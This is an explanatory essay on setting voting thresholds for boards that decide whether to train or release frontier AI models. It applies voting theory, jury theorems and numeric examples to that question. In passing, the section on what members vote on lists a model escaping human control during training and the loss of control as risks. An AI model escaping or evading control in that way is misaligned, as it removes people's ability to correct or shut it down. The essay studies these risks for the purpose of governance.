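# Voting thresholds for decisions to train or deploy frontier AI models

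## What a voting threshold decides

A voting threshold is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass. Company boards, parliaments and the United Nations all use them. A board or consortium that governs a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) has to choose one before it can vote on training or releasing a model.

Suppose nine members with equal votes decide by simple majority whether to release a model, so five votes are enough. Six members would each gain 10 units of value from the release, and the other three would each lose 30. The six vote yes, and the release goes ahead. They gain 60 in total and the other three lose 90, so the group is 30 worse off than if it had not released the model.

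The members were honest and read the evidence correctly, but a yes from a member who gains 10 counts as much as a no from a member who loses 30. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, describe the same problem in a town voting on whether to build a park. The residents who would benefit a lot, such as pensioners and parents of small children, make up just under half the town. Everyone else would mildly prefer to keep the money, and their votes are enough to stop the park even when it is worth more to the first group than it would cost the second. No rule in common use avoids the problem. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, found all the main systems they surveyed unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the difficulty of designing one rule that both permits efficient decisions and protects the members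 who lose from them.

Most of the theory of voting thresholds comes from economics and from social choice, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into one decision. It was mostly written with legislatures, committees and treaty bodies in mind. Applying it to a vote on an AI model is an inference, which can fail where the model differs from the things the theory was meant to cover, such as a park.

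### The parts of a voting rule

Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, define the basic rule, under which a proposal beats the status quo if at least *k* of the *N* members vote yes, and otherwise the status quo stands. The status quo is whatever happens if the proposal fails, such as no training run or no release. Which outcome is the status quo matters a good deal. With a threshold of seven votes out of nine, any three members can block a release, or keep a training run going if the proposal is to halt it.

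A threshold can also be below one half. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices are enough to take up a case, as Dougherty and colleagues point out, and the other five cannot vote to undo that decision.

A supermajority is any threshold above one half and below unanimity. On a nine-member board, a simple majority is five votes, so a supermajority is six, seven or eight. A two-thirds rule would still let six members outvote the other three, since six of nine is exactly two thirds. The drafters also have to specify what the two thirds is a share of. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) lists the total number of board members as one possible base, and notes that some members may want to abstain because they feel uninformed or only mildly disapprove. If three of the nine abstain, two thirds of the votes cast is four votes, while two thirds of the membership is still six.

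A veto is the power of one member, or one defined group, to block a proposal alone. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, and gives each of them a veto over decisions by the treaty's technical body. Voting rules can also create a veto without explicitly granting one. Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, often in proportion to what they paid in, and a member with a large enough share can block any supermajority. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note, gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, where amendments need 85 percent of the votes and the United States is the only country that can block one alone.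 A double majority requires a proposal to pass two separate counts. For many decisions, the Council of the European Union counts both member states and the population they represent.

A minority stakeholder is a voting member whom the others can outvote and who may lose from the decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses "stakeholder" much more broadly, to mean everyone an AI system affects, including the general public. Most of those people have no vote on any lab's board, and no threshold among the members protects them directly.

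### Two ways to get it wrong

A threshold of seven would block the harmful release, because only six members want it. But it would also block a release from which six members gain 10 each and three lose 5 each, which would have left the group 45 better off. Raising the threshold makes a group less likely to pass harmful proposals but more likely to block useful ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

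The trade-off arises even when members have the same interests. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes committees whose members all want the same thing but make mistakes. Each member approves or rejects a project, which goes ahead if at least *k* members approve. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine members approves a safe model 80 percent of the time and a dangerous one 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. With a threshold of five, the group approves a dangerous model about 10 percent of the time and rejects a safe one about 2 percent of the time. With a threshold of seven, it approves a dangerous model only 0.4 percent of the time but rejects a safe one 26 percent of the time. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to reject a safe one, and on what share of the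 models put to a vote are dangerous.

A higher voting threshold also makes agreement harder to reach. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) add up two costs for a single member. The first is the cost the member expects from decisions that go against it, which falls as more people have to agree and reaches zero at unanimity. The second is the cost of getting agreement, which rises as more people have to agree. It rises fastest near unanimity, where each member's consent is indispensable and each can hold out for a better deal. They count deals that never happen as part of this second cost, so it overlaps with the error of blocking something useful.

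Their member picks a rule for a whole class of future decisions without knowing which of them it will win. Economists describe this as choosing behind a veil of ignorance, which is a demanding condition. After the vote in the example, the three losers will want unanimity and the six winners will be happy with five votes, but neither preference is much guide to which rule the nine should have agreed to at the start. Actual organisations have not converged on a single rule. By Forethought's count, about 45 percent of intergovernmental organisations after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 percent used unanimity and 20 percent used weighted votes.

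### Why a member votes no

The three members who lose 30 vote no because the release is bad for them, though they may agree that it is good for the other six. A different member might vote no because it thinks the model is dangerous for all nine, and the ballot would not show the difference.

Brennan and Pettit (1990), in *Unveiling the vote*, distinguish a preference ideal of voting, in which people vote for what they want, from a judgement ideal, in which they vote for what they think is best for everyone. Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, sorts the decisions of international bodies the same way. Governments may pursue their own interests in "preference-decisions", and Eldar's main example is the World Trade Organization. They have a duty to consider the common good in "judgment-decisions", such as some decisions of the UN Security Council or the International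 Whaling Commission. Eldar concedes that the distinction is partly a matter of degree.

The two kinds of no call for different rules, because different things would change the vote. Better test results might persuade a member who thinks the model is unsafe. They would do nothing for a member who knows it is safe and will lose its market to it. That second member might accept a payment, and the payment would repair the actual problem, namely that it was going to be poorer. Pay the worried member to vote yes and the model is exactly as dangerous as before. (Eldar does allow that buying votes can help even in judgment-decisions, for instance when a small minority is blocking a good decision for selfish reasons.)

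Votes based on beliefs also give the other members different information from votes based on interests. If three of nine competent members independently conclude that a model is dangerous, the other six have a reason to reconsider. If the three object because they will lose money, the other six learn only about those losses. So when interests conflict, a good threshold should reflect the size of the gains and losses, and *Constitutional Rules* (Aidt and Giovannoni, 2004) gives an exact formula for this. When beliefs conflict, the threshold should reflect how reliable the members' judgement is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

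In a vote on a frontier model, some members will usually vote their interest and others their conscience, and this mix can produce a bad result. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff built an example in 1994, which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises. Option A is in the interest of 40 percent of voters and option B in the interest of 60 percent. Only 20 percent of voters, spread evenly across both groups, believe that A serves the common good. If the first group votes its interest and the second votes its conscience, A wins with 52 percent, made up of the whole first group and a fifth of the second. This happens even though B is in most voters' interest and most voters think it is right. Similarly, if some members of an AI consortium vote for their own revenue and others vote their honest view of the danger, seven yes votes would not mean that seven members gain, or that seven think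 the model is safe.

Members can also be wrong about their own interests. Dougherty and colleagues model this by giving each voter a true gain from a proposal and an error in perceiving it. In one of their examples, members of a group gain 0.3 on average but underestimate the gain by 0.4, so a typical member votes against a proposal that would have helped it. A member worried about its market also has good reason to say its concern is for the world, because that objection is more respectable.

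### What the members vote on, and what they may lose

A consortium would face several decisions, and Buchanan and Tullock thought it obvious that a group should not use one rule for all its activities. Bachmann and colleagues treat authorising an AI system and later deploying it as separate collective decisions. They add that a group that has fixed its test criteria in advance may still have to vote on whether a system has met them. The dangers start before release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists theft of a model in internal use, misuse by its developers, and escape from human control before training is complete.

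| Proposal | If the vote fails | What members may face if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | No training run | The expense, theft of the model, a model that escapes control during training |
| Use the model internally | The model stays in testing | Misuse by staff, AI research moving faster than people can monitor |
| Release it to the public as a service | Outsiders get no access | Lost markets, misuse by customers |
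| Release the weights (the trained model itself, for anyone to copy and run) | The developer keeps control of the copies | The same, with no way to recall the copies |
| Stop a run or withdraw a model | The run or the service continues | Lost investment, lost customers |
| Change the voting rules | The old rules stay | Loss of a protection the member relied on when it joined |

Money could compensate for some of these harms. Lost markets are easy to compensate for, at least in principle, because the loss is itself a sum of money. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers states voting on rules that AI chips would enforce, gives an example in which a controlling share of the votes could pass a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one state. That state could estimate the damage in money. Security exposure is harder to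 compensate for. If a release gives a member's adversaries new hacking tools, money can pay for better defences, but it may not restore the member's earlier position, and some of the harm will occur before the defences are in place.

There is no sensible price for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. There is also none for a catastrophe that kills a large part of a member's population, or everyone, since there may be nobody left to pay or be paid. These harms mostly threaten all nine members together, so the minority that fears them will often differ from the majority in its beliefs rather than its interests. But a catastrophe could also fall hardest on the members least able to defend themselves.

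Both payment and a well-chosen threshold depend on knowing how large the losses are, but this is often private information, which the loser knows and others cannot check. In Aidt and Giovannoni's model, everyone may be able to see whether a reform is costly, but the rule still cannot depend on it because nobody can prove the cost to a court or an arbiter. Winners then claim that the losses are small, so that a lenient threshold applies, and losers claim that they are large. A member who would lose 5 has the same reason to say "30" as one who would lose 30. The developer also has private information, about the model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the technical teams who work with a model will be the first to know of a new risk. An outside auditor might be able to verify a test result, but nobody could verify how much a government values its security.

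Compensation means money, equity, access to the model or any other benefit given to members who lose from a decision. In the nine-member example, the winners cannot fully compensate the losers, because they gain only 60 from the release and the losers would need 90. If each loser stood to lose 15, the six winners could pay the 45 needed and keep 15 between them. This assumes that the losers receive everything the winners pay. Transfers usually carry a deadweight cost, which is value that neither side receives, such as legal fees or the loss when members have to sell equity at a discount. If a quarter of the payment were lost this way, the six would have to pay all 60 to deliver 45, and they would have no reason left to vote for the release.

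## How the size of the harm sets the threshold

In the nine-member example, the release makes the group poorer because each loser loses three times what each winner gains. If seven members gained and two lost, the group would gain 10 overall (70 minus 60). So with gains and losses of this size, seven votes is the lowest threshold that ensures any approved release benefits the group overall.

Aidt and Giovannoni derive the general version. Call each winner's gain *w* and each loser's loss *y*, and suppose that a share *p* of the members gain. The average member then gets *pw* − (1 − *p*)*y*, which is zero or more whenever

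*p* ≥ *y* / (*y* + *w*)

If members vote yes exactly when they gain, *p* is also the share of yes votes, and the best threshold is *y*/(*y* + *w*). With *w* = 10 and *y* = 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 75 percent. Three quarters of the nine-member board is 6.75, so a proposal needs seven yes votes to pass.

| Each loser's loss compared with each winner's gain | Best threshold | Votes needed out of nine |
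|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1/3 | 3 |
| Equal | 1/2 | 5 |
| Twice as large | 2/3 | 6 |
| Three times | 3/4 | 7 |
| Nine times | 9/10 | 9 |

A board of nine needs only a rough estimate of the losses, because seven votes is the right threshold for any loss between two and three and a half times the gain. Once the loss is more than eight times the gain, one member's loss outweighs eight members' gains, and the board needs unanimity. The board also doesn't have to forecast how many members will gain, because the vote counts them.

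The formula also removes the usual advantage of the status quo. Suppose the release will go ahead unless the board votes to halt it. The members who would have lost 30 from the release now gain 30 from a halt, and the others lose 10, so the threshold for halting is 10/40, which takes three of the nine votes to meet. This has the same effect as requiring seven votes to release.

Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, prove that asking board members how much they would gain or lose leads to no better decisions than asking for a yes or no, if members look alike in advance, their gains and losses are independent, and nobody can make payments. A member who wants the release will report whatever figure makes it most likely to pass, so the figures add nothing useful to a yes or no.

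### Gains and losses that vary

The gains and losses from real proposals vary. Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, shows that the formula still works with the average gain and the average loss, as long as each member's result is an independent draw from the same distribution.

Chebotarev, Malyshev and colleagues (2018), in *The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient*, analyzed a group voting on a long series of such proposals. Each proposal gives every member a random gain or loss drawn from a bell curve, and members vote for the proposals that make them richer. When the proposals are moderately bad on average, the ones that win a simple majority make the group poorer. They call this the "pit of losses". With 21 voters, it occurs when the average outcome is about 0.27 to 0.9 standard deviations below zero (the standard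 deviation measures how widely the results spread). As in the nine-member example, when the average is negative, gains tend to be small and losses large, so the winning majority gains less than the minority loses. If the proposals are even worse, hardly any pass, and voting does little damage.

The pit is deepest with seven voters, close to the size of a nine-member board, but a high enough threshold removes it. The best threshold is 50 percent (five votes out of nine) when proposals are neutral on average, 61 percent (six votes) when the average is half a standard deviation below zero, and 71 percent (seven votes) when it is a full standard deviation below.

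When proposals are good on average, the best threshold is below one half. If the mean proposal is half a standard deviation above zero, the same formula gives 39 percent, or four votes out of nine. A minority can then pass a proposal that most members dislike, but the minority's gains will usually be larger than the majority's losses. Chebotarev and colleagues add that everyone benefits in the long run, because each member will sometimes be in the minority that gains. That depends on the draws being independent, and would not hold in a consortium where the same members lost every time.

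Malyshev found that worse proposals don't always call for a higher threshold. When extreme results are fairly common, the best threshold can rise as proposals get slightly better on average. Fewer members lose, but those who still do have extreme losses, so the average loss among them goes up. Something similar could happen with AI models if better testing removed most of the small harms and left the rare, very large ones.

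Chebotarev and colleagues think a group could estimate the average from statistics. A record of past releases would be weak evidence for frontier models, because the losses people fear most have not happened yet.

### One threshold for ordinary and extreme losses

Suppose the consortium uses the same threshold for every release, and each winner always gains 10. Each loser loses 10 in the 99 percent of releases that are ordinary and 990 in the 1 percent that are dangerous. If the members could prove which kind of release they faced, they would use a threshold of 50 percent for ordinary releases, which is five votes on a board of nine, and 99 percent for dangerous ones, which requires all nine.

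Aidt and Giovannoni also work out the best single threshold for when nobody can prove it. If the loss is *y* with probability *η* and a larger amount *z* otherwise, the expected loss is *L* = *ηy* + (1 − *η*)*z*, and the threshold is

*L* / (*L* + *w*)

Here *L* is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 990 = 19.8, so the threshold is 19.8/29.8, or about 66 percent, which means six votes.

A six-vote threshold does better on average than any other single threshold, but it suits neither ordinary nor dangerous releases. It blocks ordinary releases that only five of the nine members want, each of which would have left the group 10 better off. It also allows a dangerous release that eight members want, even though the ninth member loses 990 and the group ends up 910 worse off.

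If the extreme loss is ten times larger, at 9,900, and its probability stays at 1 percent, the expected loss rises to 108.9 and the threshold to about 92 percent. A board of nine then needs unanimity for every release, including the 99 in 100 where each loser loses only 10. A loss of 990,000 with a probability of one in 10,000 gives almost the same threshold. As the loss grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100 percent, however small the probability is. Aidt and Giovannoni consider this the main drawback of a single rule, and they study alternatives such as a fee that losers can pay to trigger a stricter threshold, a limited number of vetoes, and separate thresholds for different kinds of decision.

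This argument for unanimity applies less well to an AI lab, even though almost any release might have a tiny chance of ending in catastrophe. In Aidt and Giovannoni's model, the extreme loss falls only on the losers, who know that they are losers and vote no. A catastrophe caused by a release could hit all nine members, including those who voted yes, and requiring unanimity would not prevent it if none of them had noticed the danger.

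### Harm to people without a vote

Aidt and Giovannoni count only the people who vote. Adding the outsiders takes one more term. If the harm to outsiders comes to *E* for each member of the consortium (so 9*E* in total), the release is worth *pw* − (1 − *p*)*y* − *E* per member, and the threshold becomes

(*y* + *E*) / (*y* + *w*)

In the nine-member example, an *E* of 5 raises the threshold from 75 to 87.5 percent, or eight votes. At an *E* of 10, which is what each winner gains, a release breaks even only if all nine members want it. Above 10, no threshold is high enough, because a release would do more harm than good even if all nine gained and voted yes.

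For a widely used model, *E* could easily pass that point. The nine members can gain at most 90 in total. If a release affects nine million outsiders, the total harm to them exceeds 90 once the average harm per outsider is more than a millionth of what each winner gains.

A release can also benefit outsiders. *E* is then negative, and the threshold should be lower. If *E* is −5, the threshold is 62.5 percent, or six of the nine votes. If the benefit to outsiders exceeded 30 per member, the release should go ahead even if all nine members voted against it. A high threshold chosen to protect the public could therefore block a model that would benefit them.

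The underlying problem is that members vote on their own gains and losses, which may have little to do with anyone else's. One remedy is to give outsiders some of the votes. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. They think this calls for some kind of world government, since many decisions now have worldwide effects. A consortium could more easily reserve a seat for a representative of the public, but under a seven-vote rule the other eight members could outvote that representative. Another remedy is to make members legally liable for the harm. *E* would then become their own loss, and a member whose share of it exceeded its gain would vote no.

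### The cost of reaching agreement

Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar conclusion without a formula in *w* and *y*. They weigh the harm a member expects from adverse decisions against the time and effort needed to reach agreement, so the more damage a decision can do to a member, the more votes it should need. For decisions that could take away someone's property or rights, they think a rational person would accept only a rule close to unanimity. For example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a piece of land may need the consent of nearly all the owners nearby. Without such protection, a person may prefer to have no collective decision. By the same reasoning, a state that feared for its security might stay out of an AI consortium rather than join one that decides by majority.

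They also see nothing special about a simple majority and doubt that 51 percent is much better than 49. The formula supports this view, since it sets the threshold at one half only when losses and gains are equal.

The two accounts give different reasons for accepting less than unanimity. In Aidt and Giovannoni's model, unanimity blocks proposals that would help most members and hurt a few slightly. Buchanan and Tullock would reply that the winners could pay those few to agree, but the time and haggling this takes can prevent it. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of their book, treats this obstacle as the only rational economic reason to require less than unanimity. The case for 75 percent therefore depends on payments being difficult to arrange. If the members of an AI consortium could compensate one another easily, they should consider a higher threshold than the formula gives.

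Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, objects that the sum of the two costs need not be lowest at a middle threshold. A member's expected harm may stay high until almost everyone has to agree, as in the zoning case, and each extra vote may get easier to win because people like to join a large majority. If both conditions hold, the total cost is highest at the middle thresholds, and the best choice is either unanimity or no collective decision. Nguyen also describes cases with several equally good thresholds, where the group needs some other way to choose. The first condition fits a member that fears a catastrophic release, but the second seems less likely on a small board, where the last member to agree can hold out for a better deal.

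### Can anyone add up the gains and losses?

Weighing one member's 10 against another member's 30 assumes that both numbers measure the same thing. Buchanan and Tullock reject this assumption in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*. They argue that only the individual can measure their own satisfaction, so an outside observer can call a change an improvement only if at least one person gains and nobody loses.

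They can still show that majorities waste resources. In their example, three people each pay a third of the cost of repairing roads, and the repairs are worth only five sixths of what they cost. Two of the three vote to repair their own roads. Each of them gets repairs worth five twelfths of the total cost, and the other person gets nothing. That person could have paid the other two slightly more than a twelfth of the cost each to drop the project, and all three would have been better off. This criticism assumes only that people can pay each other, so it doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

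Adding up losses is therefore fairly safe when members lose markets. For losses of security or lives, someone has to choose the numbers, and the threshold depends on that choice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept comparing interests across people but allow extra weight for those who are worse off. If the consortium counted losses to its most vulnerable members double, the 30 in the example would become 60, and the threshold would rise to 60/70, or eight votes.

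Risk raises a similar difficulty. The formula treats a certain loss of 30 as equal to a one in a hundred chance of losing 3,000, but many people would much rather take the certain loss. Manski's *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows most clearly how much this matters. It considers a planner who knows how people voted and how well off they are now, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. The planner cannot tell from the vote alone which option is better. A planner who cares only about the worst case always keeps the status quo, even if almost everyone votes for the change. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret (the gap between the result and the best result available) approves the change if the share in favour is higher than the current level of welfare. If current welfare is 0.8, the change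 needs more than 80 percent of the vote.

For people who are equally well off this is *y*/(*y* + *w*) again, since someone at 0.8 can lose at most 0.8 and gain at most 0.2. When the formula is applied to AI, the threshold depends heavily on how good the future could be, so two members who agree completely about a model's danger could still want opposite rules. If 0 stands for extinction and 1 for the best future that AI could bring, a member who thinks that future is only slightly better than the present might put today at 0.9 and want to require all nine votes, while one who thinks it is ten times better would put today at 0.1 and require only one.

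### Members who vote together or know their position

The formula also assumes that members vote yes when they gain and no when they lose. This is reasonable for a single yes-or-no question because, as Aidt and Giovannoni point out, a member with any chance of casting the deciding vote does best to vote sincerely. The assumption is less reasonable when members trade votes or belong to a bloc.

*On Optimal Group Claims at Voting in a Stochastic Environment* (Malyshev and Chebotarev, 2017) models 100 voters, half of whom vote as a bloc for any proposal that benefits the bloc on average, while the rest vote individually. When proposals are slightly harmful on average, the bloc gets richer, but the others lose more than the bloc gains. The voters' total wealth recovers if the bloc rejects proposals that bring it only a small benefit, but the bloc does best for itself by accepting them. On a board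 of nine, five allied members could pass anything under a simple majority, whereas a threshold of seven would force them to win over two others.

The argument for the formula also assumes that members choose the threshold behind a veil of ignorance. But the founders of an AI consortium would mostly know their positions, since some would own leading labs or large stocks of chips and others would have neither. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their account has little relevance to a society with a sharp, predictable division in which one side has the advantage when it writes the rules.

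A permanent division changes how much each member can expect to gain or lose under the formula. Suppose releases regularly split the board seven to two. Under a seven-vote rule they all pass, and a member who might be on either side can expect to gain about 1.1 each time. If the same two members always lose, they lose 30 each time, even though the group gains overall. They would do better to refuse to join, which gives them some bargaining power when everyone has to agree to the initial rules.

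People who know their position do not always selfishly choose low thresholds. Aidt and Giovannoni mention a model in which young voters choose a strict rule because reforms will burden them more when they are old. A lab that is ahead today might likewise want a high threshold in case it later falls behind.

### When members should have unequal votes

If the consortium knows in advance that some members have much more at stake, equal votes waste that knowledge. Azrieli and colleagues give an example with three members. Two of them would each gain 10 or lose 100 from a proposal, the third would gain or lose 1, and gains and losses are about equally likely. The best rule with equal votes is unanimity, because if only two members are in favour, there is a good chance that the one opposed would lose 100. Under unanimity, the group gains about 2.6 on average, but the member with almost nothing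 at stake can block a proposal from which the other two would each gain 10. If the proposal needs only the agreement of both high-stakes members, the average rises to 5.

In *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2014) prove that without payments the best rule weights each member by how much it expects to gain from getting its way. A proposal should pass if the expected gains of those who vote yes are at least as large as the expected losses of those who vote no. This is equivalent to ordinary weighted voting in which each member's votes equal its expected gain if it favors the proposal plus its expected loss if it opposes it, and the threshold is the sum of all members' expected losses.

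Suppose each of the consortium's nine members could gain 10 from a release, but three are especially exposed to cyberattacks and could lose 30, while the other six could lose only 10. Each exposed member then gets a weight of 40 and each of the others 20, and a proposal needs 150 out of 240. In whole votes, each exposed member has two and each of the others has one, with a threshold of eight out of twelve. The six safer members need at least one exposed member to pass a release. If all three exposed members are in favour, they need only two of the others. Those five members are fewer than the seven-vote rule would require, and the release still leaves the group 10 better off.

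Weights help only when differences in stakes are visible beforehand. If all nine members are equally likely to be the ones who lose 30, they should have equal votes, and the ordinary threshold of seven is best. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) assume that a voting rule has at least approximate information about the stakes. Without it, a deterministic rule (one that leaves nothing to chance) can lose any amount of welfare in the worst case. They point to public transit, where people who cannot afford a car have far more at stake than everyone else. Those people are easy to identify. Members of an AI consortium might dispute who was most exposed, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its exposure to get more votes.

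The right weights can also change from one decision to the next. A member that is badly exposed to a model with hacking skills may have little at stake in a model that designs proteins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow for such changes by calculating new weights for every pair of options. A consortium that wanted fixed weights would have to average them across the decisions it expected to face. Allocating votes in proportion to investment is simpler, but investment may be a poor guide to what a member could lose, even if it is a fair guide to what the member could gain. If each of the six safer members had invested twice as much as each exposed member, the six would hold 80 percent of the votes and could pass the harmful release under a 75 percent threshold.

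## Votes as judgements about whether a model is safe

Now suppose that all nine members would gain from releasing a safe model and lose from releasing a dangerous one. They disagree only because they have seen different evidence or interpreted it differently. A yes vote then means that a member thinks the model is safe, and the purpose of voting is to pool what the members know.

The classic argument for pooling knowledge this way is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 90 percent of the time in a group of nine and 98 percent of the time in a group of 25.

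The first condition fails when the evidence misleads most of the voters. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) includes this case in its model. If the standard safety tests miss some kinds of danger, for example, each member of a nine-person board might approve a safe model 90 percent of the time but also approve a dangerous one 60 percent of the time. A simple majority would then approve 73 percent of dangerous models, which is worse than any member would do alone. Requiring seven votes cuts this to 23 percent and still approves 95 percent of safe models. Yes votes are still evidence of safety because safe models tend to get more of them, but the board has to require more than five.

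### How many approvals are enough

As in Sah and Stiglitz's committees, the best threshold depends on how likely and how costly wrong approvals and wrong refusals are. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine these considerations in one number, κ (kappa). It is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, meaning the odds before anyone votes, multiplied by the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a wrong refusal:

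κ = (chance unsafe ÷ chance safe) × (cost of a wrong approval ÷ cost of a wrong refusal)

If the odds are 1 to 100 that a model is unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one, κ is 10.

Raising a board's threshold from *k* votes to *k* + 1 changes the decision only when exactly *k* members approve. Whether the board should raise it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that exactly *k* members approve a safe model divided by the probability that exactly *k* approve an unsafe one. If the ratio is below κ, approving on *k* votes does more harm than good and the threshold should go up. The best threshold is the smallest number of votes whose ratio is at least κ.

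Suppose the nine members vote honestly and independently, and each is right 70 percent of the time about safe and unsafe models alike. A yes vote is then 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely if the model is safe, and a no vote is 7/3 times as likely if it is unsafe. Each no cancels one yes, so with *s* yes votes and 9 − *s* no votes the likelihood ratio is

(7/3)^(2*s* − 9)

| Yes votes | Likelihood ratio | κ for which this is the best threshold | Unsafe models approved at this threshold | Safe models refused at this threshold |
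|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.43 to 2.3 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 12.7 | 2.3 to 12.7 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 69 | 12.7 to 69 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 8 | 377 | 69 to 377 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 9 | 2,050 | 377 to 2,050 | 0.002% | 96% |

Approval therefore needs five votes when κ is 1, six when it is 10, eight when it is 100 and all nine when it is 1,000. If κ is above 2,050, the board should refuse the model even if all nine members approve, because nine people who are each right 70 percent of the time cannot provide enough evidence to justify approval.

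A rough estimate of κ is often good enough, since each threshold is best across a more than fivefold range of κ. Li and Hai suggest estimating the odds from past cases whose outcome is known, and checking which thresholds stay best across the plausible range. A board judging frontier models would have few such cases, and its plausible range for κ might run from 10 to 1,000. Any threshold from six to nine votes could then be the best one.

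When the members' judgement is this poor, a strict threshold makes the board refuse most safe models, 96 percent of them at κ = 1,000. If better testing made each member right 90 percent of the time, seven votes would be enough at the same κ. The board would then refuse only 5 percent of safe models and approve about three in every million unsafe ones, which no change of threshold alone could achieve.

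Aidt and Giovannoni's formula, which applies when members vote their interests, gives the best threshold as a share of the votes, such as three quarters, whatever the size of the board. In the calculation here, members vote on evidence and are equally reliable, so only the lead of yes votes over no votes matters. At κ = 100, a board of nine needs a lead of seven, which means a vote of eight to one. A board of 101 also needs a lead of seven, so 54 to 47 is enough. A two-thirds or three-quarters rule therefore makes less sense for judging whether a model is safe than for protecting members who would lose from it, especially in a large group.

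### When members reason about each other's votes

All of this assumes that members vote honestly. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that when conviction requires a unanimous vote, jurors may have good reason to vote dishonestly, even though they all want the right verdict. If approving a model requires a unanimous vote, approving an unsafe model corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

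Under unanimity, the vote of a member whose own evidence suggests that the model is unsafe matters only if the other eight all vote yes, because otherwise the proposal fails anyway. If those eight are honest, they each have reassuring evidence. Eight reassuring pieces of evidence and one warning are together 377 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, so the member should vote yes despite its own warning unless κ is higher than 377.

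If everyone reasoned this way, every vote would be a yes and would carry no information, so a member with a warning would do better to vote no. In equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing its own behavior, members with a warning vote yes only some of the time. For nine members at κ = 1, they do so 77 percent of the time, while members with reassuring evidence always vote yes. The board then approves 20 percent of unsafe models and refuses 48 percent of safe ones. With honest voting and a threshold of five, both error rates are 10 percent.

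Under unanimity at κ = 1, larger groups are more likely to approve an unsafe model. A group of three approves 14 percent of unsafe models, and that share approaches 23 percent as the group grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this the "Jury Paradox", in which the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity never falls to zero, however large the jury.

The members in this example are trying to correct a rule that is too strict. If they had all voted honestly under unanimity, the board would have refused 96 percent of safe models, so ignoring some warnings reduces the total number of errors. The problem arises because the board requires nine votes when five would be best for its κ. At κ = 1,000, where nine votes is the best threshold, a member with a warning should vote no even if it knows that the other eight approve, because 377 is less than 1,000. Honest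 voting is also an equilibrium at each of the other thresholds when that threshold is the best one for the board's κ.

For AI, the argument therefore counts mainly against requiring unanimity as an extra precaution on ordinary releases. It is much weaker against requiring unanimity for a model that might cause a catastrophe. Even at κ = 10, strategic members under unanimity approve 0.4 percent of unsafe models, compared with 2.5 percent under a six-vote rule with honest voting, so unanimity no longer lets more unsafe models through. The six-vote rule is still better at κ = 10 because it refuses 27 percent of safe models, while strategic members under unanimity refuse 86 percent.

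Majority rule can also give people a reason to vote against their own judgement. In an example by Deng and colleagues, landlords vote on a tax that they want only if it will raise rents. Each has a hunch, which is right 90 percent of the time if the tax raises rents and 60 percent of the time if it lowers them. If a large number of landlords vote their hunches, the majority is almost always right. But a single vote matters only in a tie, and a tie is much more likely if the tax lowers rents, when the expected split is 60 to 40, than if it raises them, when the expected split is 90 to 10. A landlord who considers only the case where their vote matters should therefore always vote against the tax. Deng and colleagues point out that no large group of landlords would gain by abandoning honest voting together, and that many later studies found that the jury theorem's conclusion still holds when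 people vote strategically.

People sometimes vote against their own evidence. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) put laboratory subjects in groups of three or six, gave each one private information about which of two states was true, and had them vote under majority rule or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects whose own information pointed to innocence voted for the equivalent of conviction, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. (If evidence is right 70 percent of the time and both errors are equally bad, the prediction is 31 percent of such subjects in groups of three and 65 percent in groups of six.) The subjects seem to have understood that their vote mattered only if everyone else voted to convict. But unanimity was less dangerous than the theory suggests, since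 it produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

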